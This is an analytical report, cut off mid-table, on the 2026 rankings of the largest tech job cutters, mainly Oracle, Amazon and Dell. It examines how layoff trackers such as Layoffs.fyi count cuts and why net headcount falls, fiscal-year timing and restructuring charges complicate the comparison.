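# Oracle, Amazon and Dell as the largest tech job cutters of 2026

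## The September 2026 ranking and the terms needed to read it

Oracle, Amazon and Dell cut more jobs than any other technology companies in 2026, according to a count that news outlets carried at the start of September. The count comes from Layoffs.fyi's *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, a public website where a startup founder has tallied tech layoffs since 2020 using press reports, company statements and filings. Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026), an Indian news report of 2 September, lists close to 21,000 job cuts at Oracle, 17,267 at Amazon, 11,000 at Dell and 10,400 at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Microsoft was next with about 4,800, followed by PayPal, Block and Cisco with roughly 4,000 or more each.

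The tracker's total for the year to that date was 123,305 jobs at 289 companies. Oracle, Amazon and Dell together make up 49,267 of those jobs, or 40%. Adding Meta brings the share to 48%, which leaves the other 285 companies with an average of about 223 jobs each. The total, and any comparison between years, therefore depends heavily on a few large entries. The Free Press Journal reported that 2026 had already overtaken the whole of 2025, for which Layoffs.fyi had 122,606 jobs at 278 companies. The difference was 699 jobs, and a 4% overcount in Oracle's figure alone would account for all of it.

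Amazon has cut jobs twice more since then. In October, *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a round of fewer than 1,000, mainly in the division that oversees the company's shopping website. In December, Amazon confirmed another round of fewer than 1,000 (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*). Even with both rounds added, Amazon's total would stay below 19,300 and behind Oracle's September figure.

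The bigger problem is that the top three entries measure different things. The figures for Oracle and Dell match how much each company's workforce shrank over a fiscal year that began in 2025. Amazon's figure is based mainly on a round of cuts the company announced in January 2026.

### The three companies

Oracle sells databases, business software and cloud computing, or computing capacity that customers rent over the internet. It had about 141,000 full-time employees on 31 May 2026, about 49,000 of them in the United States, according to Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026). In AI, Oracle mostly rents out servers with graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train and run AI models. Its cloud business as a whole grew from 43% to 51% of revenue in one year.

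Amazon runs online and physical stores, makes devices such as the Kindle, sells advertising and rents out computing through Amazon Web Services (AWS). It had about 1,576,000 full-time and part-time employees on 31 December 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). Amazon also designs AI chips, called Trainium, and holds a stake in the AI developer Anthropic. In its second-quarter 2026 results, Amazon said AWS's AI business was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as large long-term customers for Trainium. All this requires heavy capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and their equipment. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), writing for S&P Global, put Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026 at about $220 billion.

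Dell makes personal computers, servers and data storage systems, and had about 97,000 employees on 30 January 2026, according to Dell Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2026). Its AI business sells servers for training and running models, and grew so fast that Dell began to report its revenue separately that winter. Dell Technologies (2026) announced in February that the company's annual revenue had risen 19% to a record $113.5 billion. Its workforce shrank over the same year.

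Oracle and Dell lost a much larger share of their workforces than Amazon did. Morningstar's *Oracle Corp*, a company profile, lists Oracle's earlier headcount as 162,000, so a fall of 21,000 is 13%. Dell went from about 108,000 employees to 97,000, a drop of 10%. Amazon's 17,267 job cuts were about 1% of its whole workforce, which includes the people who pick and pack orders. But the January cuts fell on corporate staff, a far smaller group, so the percentage understates the effect on them.

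### Layoffs, attrition and net headcount change

In a **layoff**, an employer ends a person's job for business reasons rather than for misconduct. **Attrition** means departures that the employer did not order, mainly resignations and retirements. A company can shrink without layoffs by not filling the posts of people who leave.

**Net headcount change** is the number of employees at the end of a period minus the number at the start. It equals hires minus all departures, whatever their cause.

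A hypothetical firm starts the year with 1,000 employees. It lays off 100 people, another 50 resign, and it hires 60, so it ends the year with 910, a drop of 90. Someone who knew only the two headcounts might report 90 layoffs, when there were 100. A second hypothetical firm also goes from 1,000 employees to 910, but only because 90 people resign and it hires no one. The headcounts are the same for both firms, so a reader can't tell from them which one laid people off.

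If layoffs and attrition are the only ways out, the arithmetic is:

layoffs = fall in headcount + hires − attrition

For the firm that laid people off, that gives 90 + 60 − 50 = 100. Layoffs exceed the net fall when a company hires more people than it loses to attrition, and are smaller than the net fall when it hires fewer. Without hiring and attrition figures, a reader can't tell which case applies or how large the difference is.

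Reporters often confuse layoffs with the net fall in headcount. *Oracle lays off 21,000 employees in just 12 months* (Uko, 2026) uses "layoffs" for a number that matches the net fall in Oracle's headcount. That number may be higher or lower than the number of layoffs. The two would be equal only by coincidence, if Oracle hired exactly as many people as left by other routes.

Dell's case shows why the difference matters. The company attributes its smaller workforce to several measures, including reorganisations and limits on outside hiring, so some of the 11,000 may be people who left voluntarily and whom Dell chose not to replace. Dell also sold Secureworks, a cybersecurity company, on 3 February 2025, in the first days of the year in question. If Dell's opening headcount included Secureworks employees, part of the fall comes from their transfer to the new owner.

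### Filings, notices and charges

A **fiscal year** is a company's accounting year, which may differ from the calendar year. Amazon's matches the calendar year, and Oracle's ends on 31 May. Dell's lasts 52 or 53 weeks and ends on the Friday nearest 31 January. Companies usually name a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends, so Dell's "fiscal 2026" ended before February 2026.

The **10-K** is the annual report that a company listed in the United States files with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. The 10-Q is the shorter quarterly version. The headcounts come from the 10-K's description of the business, which is outside the audited accounts, and the companies do not all count the same people. Oracle's figure covers full-time employees, while Amazon's includes part-timers but excludes contractors and temporary staff. All three companies give approximate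 numbers, apparently rounded to the nearest thousand, so the difference between two of them can be off by as much as a thousand either way. Amazon's 17,267 looks much more exact than Oracle's 21,000 or Dell's 11,000 because of how the numbers were produced, which is not evidence that it is more accurate.

A **WARN notice** is the advance notice of mass layoffs that larger US employers must give under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. Employers file these notices by state and site, so they are good evidence of where and when layoffs occur but poor evidence of a worldwide total. *Major layoffs of 2026* (Mullick, 2026) cites a notice that Amazon filed in Washington state for 2,200 jobs, 401 of them tied to facility closures. News of the notice came in early February, and departures were to start in April. *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring* (Gulf News,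 2026) reports another notice, covering about 600 jobs at a single logistics site in Homestead, Florida, with departures between 2 July and 30 September.

Adding WARN notices to announced totals can count the same jobs twice. Mullick lists the 2,200 Washington jobs as cut in addition to the 16,000 that Amazon had announced a few days earlier. But a state notice that follows a company-wide announcement so closely may just give the location of jobs already in the announced total.

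A **restructuring charge** is the cost, mostly severance pay, that a company books for a reorganisation. It is evidence that the company expects to cut jobs and of roughly how much it expects to pay, but it can appear in the accounts a quarter or more before employees leave. Amazon booked about $2.7 billion of estimated severance in 2025, mostly for job cuts it was still planning, according to the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its annual report. It booked $1.8 billion of that in the third quarter, which ended in September. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) reported that Amazon confirmed the layoff of 14,000 corporate employees only in late October.

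Many accounts of these cuts, including Uko's report on Oracle, also name AI as the cause, which can mean two things. **Replacement by AI** means that a company cuts a job because an AI system now does the work. A company may also cut jobs to free money for AI spending, whether or not any AI system could do them. The figure to watch for the second explanation is **free cash flow**, the cash that a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure.

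### Three periods on one timeline

The chart below sets out the months that each company's figure covers. Each letter stands for a month, from February 2025 to August 2026.

```
         2025                             2026
         F  M  A  M  J  J  A  S  O  N  D  J  F  M  A  M  J  J  A
Dell     ====================================
Oracle               ====================================
Amazon                                    ========================
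```

Dell's period runs from 1 February 2025 to 30 January 2026. Oracle's runs from 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026, starting the day after the fiscal year covered by its *Fiscal Year 2025 Form 10-K* (2025) ended. Amazon's runs from 1 January 2026 to the date the ranking came out.

January 2026 is the only month that all three periods share. Eleven of Dell's twelve months fall in 2025, as do seven of Oracle's. Some of the people counted in a ranking of 2026 layoffs had therefore left their jobs in 2025, and that may well be true of most of those at Dell. They probably appear under 2026 because the news came out that year. Dell disclosed its 10% reduction on 16 March, according to NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026), and the press had Oracle's figure by 23 June.

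The bars for Oracle and Dell also cover the months when employees joined and left, while Amazon's covers the months when news of cuts appeared. Amazon employees could leave much later, as with the Washington jobs that were to end from April.

Amazon would rank first if its cuts were counted over Oracle's fiscal year. Within those twelve months, Amazon announced 14,000 corporate cuts in October 2025, which the 2026 list leaves out, and about 16,000 more on 28 January 2026. Together these come to about 30,000 jobs, against a net fall of 21,000 at Oracle. This comparison, like the September ranking, is rough because it sets announced cuts against a net change in headcount. Oracle may have laid off more people than its headcount fell by.

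Oracle's 21,000 also excludes any job cuts after 31 May. The Free Press Journal mentioned reports of around 3,000 layoffs at Oracle in India in September, which fall in the company's fiscal 2027.

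## How Layoffs.fyi and other trackers arrive at their totals

Roger Lee, who is based in San Francisco, started Layoffs.fyi in March 2020 as a pandemic project, hoping to help people who had lost their jobs find companies that were hiring. He still runs the site, and its database now lists more than 4,400 layoffs at more than 2,900 tech companies. Anyone may use the data for free with attribution, which probably helps explain why so many news reports rely on it.

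### What Lee counts

Lee's short methodology note on Layoffs.fyi says he includes a layoff if the media have reported it, the company has announced it, or it has been "otherwise verified", and that he links each entry to a source. He leaves out rumours and unverified reports because he puts accuracy before completeness, so he expects his totals to be too low and asks readers to tell him about layoffs he has missed.

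Some companies also announce layoffs without saying how many jobs they will cut. Keenable's *Layoffs.fyi now counts 115,430 tech workers cut across 152 companies* (2026), an automatically generated extract of the site's company pages, has 143 entries from January 2025 to July 2026. Of these, 46 give only a percentage, such as Lucid Motors' 12% cut, or no figure at all. These entries can't add to a total of jobs, though they presumably still add to the number of companies. The extract is far from complete. Its other 97 entries come to 41,605 jobs, about a third of Lee's total for 2026 alone, so the share of entries without a job count could be quite different in the full database.

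The methodology note has no rule for dating entries, but each entry seems to take the date of the first news of the cuts, not the date when people left. LatestLY's *Tech Layoffs* (2026), an Indian news report of 2 May, has a table of the year's largest cuts. The table doesn't name its source, but its figures for Oracle, Amazon and Dell match those in LatestLY's *Tech Layoffs 2026* (2026), an April report that cites Layoffs.fyi. The table lists Amazon's 16,000 cuts under 22 January, six days before Amazon announced them, and Meta's 8,000 under 17 April, although Meta let those people go in May, according to Gulf News.

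Dell's entry fits that rule, and the same thing happens late in the year. eBay and HubSpot announced cuts in October 2026 but expect to complete most of them in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026).

Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* separately lists every layoff that the company or the press attributed to AI, whether the reason was to pay for AI investment, replace people with AI, or respond to a market that AI has disrupted. Lee told Crunchbase News that 33% of the layoffs he tracked in 2026 were attributed to AI, up from 1% in 2024, EconoTimes reported. These are shares of layoff events, so a cut of 20 jobs counts as much as one of 20,000. Lee also said that the largest cases attributed to AI did not establish that AI systems had taken over the work.

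### Oracle's entry

Oracle's entry appears to have begun as a bank's estimate. In March, Oracle told employees by email that it was their last day, and news reports put their number between 10,000 and 30,000, according to Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026). The top of that range came from the investment bank TD Cowen, whose estimate of as many as 30,000 cuts had appeared in several outlets, according to CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Sales, Engineering, Security*.

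By 7 April, Lee had listed nearly 30,000 job cuts at Oracle, about 42% of his total for the year so far. His rule against unverified reports evidently doesn't exclude an analyst's estimate that the press has repeated, even one at the top of a very wide range.

The table below compares the two LatestLY reports with two later ones. The late-June total comes from TechRepublic's *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as It Rebuilds Around AI*, which cites Reuters.

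| Date in 2026 | Total jobs | Companies | Oracle's entry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 71,447 | 80 | nearly 30,000 | LatestLY |
| 2 May | 92,272 | 80 | 30,000 | LatestLY |
| Late June | more than 119,800 | 196 | not given | TechRepublic |
| 2 September | 123,305 | 289 | close to 21,000 | Free Press Journal |

Both the first and the last row cite Layoffs.fyi for Oracle's figure, so Lee did lower the entry, by about 9,000 jobs, at some point between April and September. (The number of companies in the first two rows is less trustworthy. It stayed at 80 while the total grew by more than 20,000 jobs, so one of the two is probably out of date.)

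The month of the revision is less certain. The new figure matches the fall in headcount in Oracle's annual report, which the press covered in June, so Lee probably made the change after that. TechRepublic's article is about the same report, so the total it quotes was current when the report came out and most likely still included the old figure.

The summer figures also support this. Lee's total grew by only about 3,500 jobs between late June and 2 September, but Microsoft announced about 4,800 cuts in July, Zillow cut 500 jobs and Etsy cut close to 220, according to the Free Press Journal. Those three add up to about 5,500. Unless Lee had already listed Microsoft's round by late June, he must have taken at least 2,000 jobs off another entry, and Oracle's is the only one known to have shrunk. If he revised it in that period, new entries added about 12,500 jobs over the summer, and the revision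 offset most of them. This is an inference, since Lee doesn't seem to have said when he made the change.

The new figure of 21,000 has a firmer source than TD Cowen's earlier estimate of job cuts, but it measures the net change in headcount over a period that began in June 2025. If Lee's 2025 list includes Oracle layoffs from the second half of that year, the same people may now be counted in both 2025 and 2026.

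Old snapshots of the tracker also circulate as if they were current. Keenable's extract gives 115,430 jobs at 152 companies as the live total on 2 September, the same day the Free Press Journal reported 123,305 at 289. *AI-linked layoffs in US spark new wave of one-person start-ups* (Garekar, 2026) had already given a total of more than 115,000 on 7 June, so Keenable's figure is probably a stored copy from June. Anyone who took it as current would think the total had fallen.

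### Other tallies

TradingPlatforms, a British firm that connects traders with brokers, counted 153,965 tech jobs cut by 2 July, Gulf News reported. That is about 34,000 more than Lee's total a week or so earlier. Layoff research serves as publicity for a firm like this. Its analysts drew on several databases of WARN notices, the news site TechCrunch, the job platform TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi itself, according to HR Dive (2026). TradingPlatforms also ranks Oracle first, but this doesn't independently confirm Lee's ranking because the firm used Layoffs.fyi as a source.

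A single entry accounts for almost half of the gap. TradingPlatforms ranks Cognizant, an IT services company, third with up to 15,000 cuts, the upper limit of a restructuring plan. Cognizant is missing from the top companies in the Free Press Journal's September ranking, where 15,000 cuts would have put it ahead of Dell. Lee must have left the plan out, entered it with a much smaller number, or entered it without a number.

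Dell is missing from the largest TradingPlatforms entries in Gulf News's report, although 11,000 jobs would have put it ahead of Meta. This is most likely because Dell's figure comes from a yearly fall in headcount, which TradingPlatforms may not treat as a layoff. If so, Dell is among the top three job cutters of 2026 only in rankings that include such falls.

TradingPlatforms put Oracle's job cuts at 25,254 on 26 June and 25,754 by 2 July, after Oracle cut around 600 jobs in Romania. Both figures lie between the estimate of 30,000 and the net fall of 21,000, and both came after Oracle's annual report. It isn't clear how the analysts reached such exact numbers when Oracle gives its own headcount only approximately.

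Their breakdown by country can also mislead. HR Dive reports 121,072 cuts in the United States and only 2,577 in India, and compares these with the two countries' populations. Yet LatestLY reports that about 12,000 of Oracle's spring cuts were in India, and Cognizant expects India to take the largest share of its cuts. The breakdown makes sense only if the analysts assigned each cut to the country of the company's headquarters, not the country where people lost their jobs.

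Broad tallies can also include workers who were not laid off. IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025), a post from an engineers' society, lists 5,000 cuts at the chipmaker STMicro. STMicro had announced 2,800 job cuts, and around 2,000 more employees were to leave through attrition, with the whole reduction taking three years.

TrueUp's totals are higher still. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that TrueUp had counted 196,349 people for 2026 by 23 October, the source of the "196,000" in that month's headlines. Gonzales warns that the figure includes announced reductions and non-technical jobs. These inclusions explain little of the gap with Layoffs.fyi, because Lee also counts announced cuts and office staff of all kinds. The two trackers probably differ more in which companies they treat as tech and in how readily they accept unconfirmed numbers.

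Two other counts cover only the United States. Crunchbase, a business data company, estimated that tech employers laid off at least 94,046 people there from January to August, EconoTimes reported. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the cuts announced by US employers in all industries. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put November's total at 75,321, up 71% from October.

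| Tally | What it covers | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | Tech companies worldwide | 123,305 by 2 September | 122,606, full year |
| TradingPlatforms | Tech companies worldwide | 153,965 by 2 July | 246,000, full year |
| TrueUp | Tech companies, including announced cuts | 196,349 by 23 October | about 246,000, full year |
| Crunchbase | US tech workers | at least 94,046, January to August | about 80,500, same months |
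| Challenger | Announced cuts by US employers, all industries | 75,321 in November | 71,321 in November |

The Crunchbase figure for 2025 can be calculated from the 16.8% rise that EconoTimes reports. TradingPlatforms gives the same 2025 total as TrueUp and may well have taken it from there.

### Whether 2026 had passed 2025

The 2026 total was only 699 jobs higher than the 2025 total, so moving 350 jobs from 2026 to 2025 would reverse the order. That is about 3% of Dell's entry, most of which probably belongs in 2025. Without that entry, the 2026 total would have been 112,305, more than 10,000 below the 2025 total.

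The objection is weaker if Lee's 2025 total includes the same kind of Dell entry. Each year's total would then contain one year of Dell's shrinkage, counted about eleven months late, and the two errors would roughly cancel out.

It is unclear whether such an entry exists. NerdWallet lists Intel, Amazon, Tesla, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not Dell, as companies that announced waves of more than 10,000 layoffs in 2025. That list can't be right for 2025, since IEEE ComSoc put Meta's layoffs at only 3,720 by that October. Keenable's extract for 2025 doesn't settle the question either. Its largest event is Dell's 11,000, so it omits the bigger Oracle and Amazon entries, and a missing Dell entry would prove nothing.

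Late changes to the 2025 total are a smaller worry. In the spring, NerdWallet put the total at 122,549 jobs and 257 companies. By September, Lee had added 21 companies but only 57 jobs, perhaps because many of the late entries had no job count.

TrueUp's figures contradict the claim. By 23 October, its 2026 total was about 50,000 short of its total for 2025. At the average pace since January, it would end the year at about 242,000, slightly below 2025. The pace has slowed since mid-May, when TrueUp had already counted more than 135,700 people, according to CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026). At the rate since then, the year would end at about 222,000. In June, TradingPlatforms predicted 306,193 for the year, close to double its count for the first half.

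Crunchbase's comparison is fairer in one way, because it uses the same eight months of each year, and it does show a rise. But it covers only the United States, and it ends in August, so it leaves out the 14,000 cuts Amazon announced in October 2025 and makes that year's total look smaller.

Layoffs in the first eight months of 2026 were probably higher than in the same months of 2025, at least in the United States. The stronger claim, that 2026 had overtaken all of 2025 by September, depends on one tracker and on how it counts a few hundred jobs. Lee's total for 2024 was 152,922, higher than for either 2025 or 2026.

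### The ranking since September

Lee's counters update automatically, but the Free Press Journal's report of 2 September appears to be the latest to give both his total and his figures for the top companies. Based on later news, Oracle and Amazon are probably still first and second.

Oracle cut more jobs in mid-September but did not disclose how many, according to *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* (Hale, 2026). Under Lee's rules, such a round adds nothing to Oracle's total until a company statement or press report supplies a number. Besides the two later rounds already mentioned, Amazon made a cut in its Devices and Services unit in October that affected no more than 250 people, according to Reuters figures cited by EconoTimes. With all three rounds added, Amazon would have at most about 19,500 cuts, still short of Oracle's 21,000. Amazon could overtake Oracle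 if Lee lowered Oracle's entry again, but nothing suggests that he has.

The other large October rounds were too small to change the top of the list. Netflix planned to cut roughly 1,000 jobs and HubSpot nearly 660, and Reuters estimated about 1,100 cuts at eBay. Tech cuts may have been heavier in November, since Blumenfeld names technology among the industries where that month's US cuts were concentrated.

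Dell's third place is the least secure. Meta was only 600 jobs behind in September, so one more medium-sized round of layoffs would put it ahead. Cognizant would pass both if Lee entered its plan at the full 15,000 job cuts.

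## What Oracle's annual report shows

Oracle's 21,000 figure comes from two total headcounts. Its 10-Ks for fiscal 2025 and 2026 also break down the workforce by region and function, so comparing the two reports shows where the workforce shrank.

| | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All employees** | 162,000 | 141,000 | −21,000 | −13% |
| United States | 58,000 | 49,000 | −9,000 | −16% |
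| Other countries | 104,000 | 92,000 | −12,000 | −12% |
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −7,000 | −14% |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 | −19% |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −3,000 | −8% |
| Cloud and software | 29,000 | 26,000 | −3,000 | −10% |
| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −1,000 | −8% |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | −33% |

Research and development lost the most people, and sales and marketing lost the largest share of its staff among the big groups. Together they made up half of the workforce in May 2025 and accounted for 62% of the fall in headcount. The United States had 36% of the employees and accounted for 43% of the fall. Engadget couldn't tell how many US employees had lost their jobs, but the two reports together give the net fall there.

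Because the headcounts are rounded to the nearest thousand, the percentages for small groups mean little. Hardware could have shrunk by one person, from 2,500 to 2,499, or by 57%, from 3,499 to 1,500. The percentages for larger groups are more reliable. Allowing for rounding, research and development shrank by 12% to 16% and sales and marketing by 16% to 22%, so sales and marketing shrank faster. The whole company shrank by 12.4% to 13.5%.

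The "cloud and software" group was called "cloud services and license support operations" in the 2025 report. Oracle renamed the matching part of its business at about the same time, so probably only the name changed. If Oracle also moved employees between groups, the percentages for those groups would be slightly wrong, but the total would not be affected.

Long-serving employees left too. People with ten years or more at Oracle made up 30% of its employees in 2025 and 31% in 2026, or about 48,600 and 43,700 people. Their number fell by 10%, nearly as much as the 13% fall in the whole workforce, even though some employees will have reached their tenth year in between.

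### Why the fall is not a count of layoffs

The 21,000 is a net fall in headcount, so hiring makes it smaller and attrition makes it larger. Oracle's 10-K doesn't give figures for hiring or attrition. Engadget nevertheless described the 21,000 as "a more concrete number of people who had lost their jobs" than the estimates from March.

There is some evidence that Oracle kept hiring. In fiscal 2026 it filled 20% of its open positions above entry level with its own employees, down from 29% the year before, and presumably filled most of the others from outside. When Oracle cut more jobs in September 2026, after the fiscal year had ended, Hale reported that it was still recruiting for AI and data centre roles.

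Attrition has the opposite effect, and it is unlikely to be small at a company of this size. Oracle had an average of roughly 150,000 employees over the year, so if only 5% resigned or retired, about 7,500 people would have left that way.

The estimates that circulated in the spring can at least be checked against the formula for layoffs. If Oracle laid off 30,000 people over the fiscal year, it must have hired 9,000 more people than it lost to attrition, which means about 16,500 hires if attrition was 5%. If it laid off only 10,000, attrition must have exceeded hiring by 11,000. Neither is impossible, but both require a large gap between hiring and attrition.

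LatestLY reported about 12,000 spring layoffs in India, which would account for the entire net fall in Oracle's headcount outside the United States. But Oracle was also cutting jobs in other countries that year. Either it hired many people abroad, or the Indian figure is too high, or many of the laid-off employees in India were still on the payroll on 31 May.

Notice periods can cause the last of these. Eurofound (2025), the EU agency that records large restructurings, lists an Oracle plan announced on 5 September 2025 to cut more than 3,000 jobs worldwide, 404 of them in Romania. The Romanian departures were to run from 3 November to 3 January, and employees there received extended paid notice. If Oracle counts people on paid notice as employees, some of those it laid off in spring 2026 are still in the 141,000. The opening figure of 162,000 would also include people on notice, so the two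 effects partly cancel out.

### The Fiscal 2026 Restructuring Plan

Oracle's accounts also show the cost of the cuts. The company began its Fiscal 2026 Restructuring Plan between June and August 2025 and estimated that it would cost up to $1.6 billion, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for that quarter. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Oracle had disclosed the plan in the previous quarter, but the disclosure came earlier. Oracle raised the estimate to $2.1 billion in March 2026, according to CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth* (2026).

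| Quarter | Booked under the plan | Booked so far | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | $415 million | $415 million | $1,614 million |
| September–November 2025 | $411 million | $826 million | $1,614 million |
| December 2025–February 2026 | $156 million | $982 million | about $2,100 million |
| March–May 2026 | $822 million | $1,804 million | $2,103 million |

The last-quarter figure is the year's total minus the $982 million CRN reports for the first nine months. Of the $489 million increase in the estimate, $302 million (more than 60%) was for the cloud and software business.

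Oracle's previous restructuring plan cost $746 million over fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined. The new plan cost 2.4 times as much in its first year.

Three slightly different totals for fiscal 2026 appear in Oracle's annual report, and they are easy to mix up:

- **$1,804 million** is what Oracle booked under the 2026 plan.
- **$1,779 million** is its restructuring expense for the year. It is $25 million lower because Oracle also reduced its cost estimates for older plans.
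- **$1,838 million** is "restructuring and other" expense, which adds $59 million of other operating costs.

The last figure compares with $374 million in fiscal 2025, so the cost rose almost fivefold. Restructuring expense alone rose nearly sixfold, from $299 million.

None of the three figures is the amount of cash Oracle paid out. By 31 May, it had paid $1,236 million under the 2026 plan and still owed $567 million. The Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that Oracle "spent" $1.84 billion on severance payments and other exit costs, but that is the expense in its accounts.

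The plan's cost is split across the company in roughly the same way as the fall in headcount. Oracle assigned 42% of the cost to "other", which covers severance for employees outside its three operating businesses and some other plan costs. Those employees should mainly work in research and development and in general and administrative roles, since Oracle reports both kinds of expense separately from the businesses. These two groups account for 8,000 of the 21,000-person fall, or 38%. Services account for 17% of the cost and 14% of the fall. This match makes it more likely that the plan, rather than ordinary turnover, produced most of the fall, but it doesn't prove it, because layoffs and resignations could be spread across the company in similar proportions.

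### Cost per job

Dividing the $1.78 billion of restructuring expense by 21,000 gives about $85,000, but this is not a valid estimate of the average severance payment because both numbers are wrong for that calculation.

The 21,000 figure includes people who resigned or retired, who would not normally receive severance, and leaves out some who did receive it because new hires offset their departures. The cost per layoff would be about $59,000 if Oracle laid off 30,000 people and about $119,000 if it laid off 15,000.

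The $1.78 billion isn't all severance, since restructuring expense can include the cost of ending contracts and leaving offices. Oracle had also booked some of it for employees who had not yet left. The total is lower than the cost of the year's cuts because of the $25 million reduction for older plans.

Even a correct average would be a poor guide to what any one person received, because pay and severance law differ widely between the United States, Romania and India, and severance packages in Romania depended on length of service.

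### Estimating when the jobs went

The headcounts cover only the start and end of the year, but the charges roughly indicate when the jobs went. By 30 November 2025, Oracle had booked $826 million under the plan, or 46% of the year's cost. It booked the other 54% between December and May, mostly in the final quarter, when it sent the March emails. If headcount fell in step with the charges, about 9,600 of the 21,000 jobs had gone by the end of November and about 11,400 went later.

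This estimate is loose, partly because charges can come well before departures. In the plan's first quarter, Oracle booked $415 million but paid out only $62 million of it. For some employees in Romania, the first possible departure date was more than two months after that quarter ended.

Oracle also recorded some charges after the cuts they relate to. Of the $1,804 million, $164 million came from changes to the estimated cost of earlier actions under the same plan. Severance also costs less per person where pay is low, so if the spring cuts fell heavily on India, as the press reported, they would account for a larger share of the jobs than of the cost.

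Cash payments provide a second estimate of when the jobs were cut. Companies usually pay severance when people leave or later, so payments tend to lag departures, while charges tend to come before them. Oracle had paid $455 million by the end of November, 37% of the cash it paid under the plan during the year. If the same share of the fall in headcount came by then, about 7,700 of the jobs were cut before December and 13,300 after.

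Both methods place more than half of the fall in headcount in the second half of the fiscal year, but a large part of it still took place in 2025. Even the higher estimate for the second half, 13,300, is well below Amazon's 17,267, and it includes December 2025. If Layoffs.fyi had counted only the part of Oracle's net fall that took place in 2026, Amazon would have been first in the September ranking. Oracle could still deserve first place if it laid off far more people than its headcount fell by, or if it made large cuts over the summer, but the annual report doesn't show whether it did either.

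### What happened to staff costs

Oracle's total operating expenses rose by $7.0 billion in fiscal 2026, mainly because of its data centres, even though it lost 13% of its employees. Any savings on staff therefore show up only in particular lines of the accounts.

Oracle's savings are clearest in sales and marketing, where expenses fell by $320 million, mostly because total employee costs fell. In research and development, employee-related expenses rose by $234 million even though the staff shrank by 14%.

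Part of the explanation is stock. Oracle pays many employees partly in shares, and the cost of this for research and development rose by $167 million. That leaves an increase of roughly $67 million for salaries and everything else. (The $234 million excludes currency effects, so the remainder is approximate.)

Timing probably explains more. The headcount covers only employees on the last day of the fiscal year, while the expenses cover all twelve months. An engineer who left at the end of March isn't counted in the 43,000 but drew a salary for ten months. Severance doesn't explain the rise, because Oracle books it under restructuring.

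Costs fell in the quarter after the employees left, but by less than the headcount, which suggests that timing was not the whole explanation. Oracle (2026) reported that research and development expenses for June to August 2026 were 4% lower than a year earlier, or 6% lower excluding stock pay. Sales and marketing expenses fell by 12%, while staff fell by 19%.

The remaining employees may therefore cost more per person, either because Oracle raised their pay or because it cut lower-paid jobs and hired for higher-paid ones. But the comparison isn't exact. Some of the cuts had probably taken effect by August 2025, so staff numbers would have fallen less between the two summers than between the two Mays. Research and development expenses also include computer equipment, which cost Oracle more in fiscal 2026.

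In services, contractors replaced some of the employees Oracle lost. Employee-related expenses there fell by $54 million in fiscal 2026, but spending on outside contractors, whom Oracle doesn't include in its headcount, rose by $37 million. Services revenue grew by 10% in the same year. The extra $37 million would pay for perhaps a few hundred contractors, so they can't have replaced most of the 3,000 employees the group lost.

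General and administrative expenses were flat once currency effects are removed, although that staff fell by about 8%.

### Charges since May 2026

At the end of fiscal 2026, Oracle expected to record another $299 million in expenses under the plan. Its restructuring and other expenses were $94 million in the next quarter, from June to August 2026, down from $415 million a year earlier.

In August, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs* covered a report that some teams faced further cuts of double-digit percentages. In September, Oracle again raised its estimate of restructuring costs, to $2.8 billion, according to Tech Times UK's *Oracle's Cold 6 AM Layoff Emails Hit Staff* (2026). The $700 million increase appeared in a filing a few days before the September layoffs, according to *Oracle закладывает дальнейший рост расходов на реструктуризацию* (2026), from the Russian trade publisher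 Открытые системы. Tech Times UK presents this as a higher estimate for the fiscal 2026 plan, so Oracle seems to have extended that plan a second time instead of starting a new one.

Oracle had booked $1.8 billion of the $2.8 billion by the end of May, so Открытые системы can't be right to describe the whole sum as this year's cost. After Oracle booked another $94 million in the summer quarter, about $900 million was left to book from September on, half of what the plan cost in the whole of fiscal 2026.

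Dividing $900 million by $85,000 would suggest more than 10,000 further job cuts, but this estimate has all the faults of the original average and also assumes that the next cuts will fall on the same mix of countries and jobs. As of early December, Oracle had not yet published its accounts for the quarter that ended on 30 November, which includes the September layoffs.

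## Dell's yearly fall in headcount

Dell's fall of 11,000 employees, like Oracle's of 21,000, is the difference between two year-end headcounts. Oracle breaks its workforce down by region and function, while Dell's 10-K of 16 March 2026 gives a single total of about 97,000 employees on 30 January 2026. The total a year earlier was about 108,000, according to *Dell's workforce drops 10% in fiscal 2025* (Singh, 2025).

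Dell's headcount fell by about 10% for the third year in a row. The headcounts below come from CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent*, and the severance figures come from Dell's 10-K.

| Fiscal year | Last day | Employees | Change | Severance booked | Severance paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 February 2023 | 133,000 | | | |
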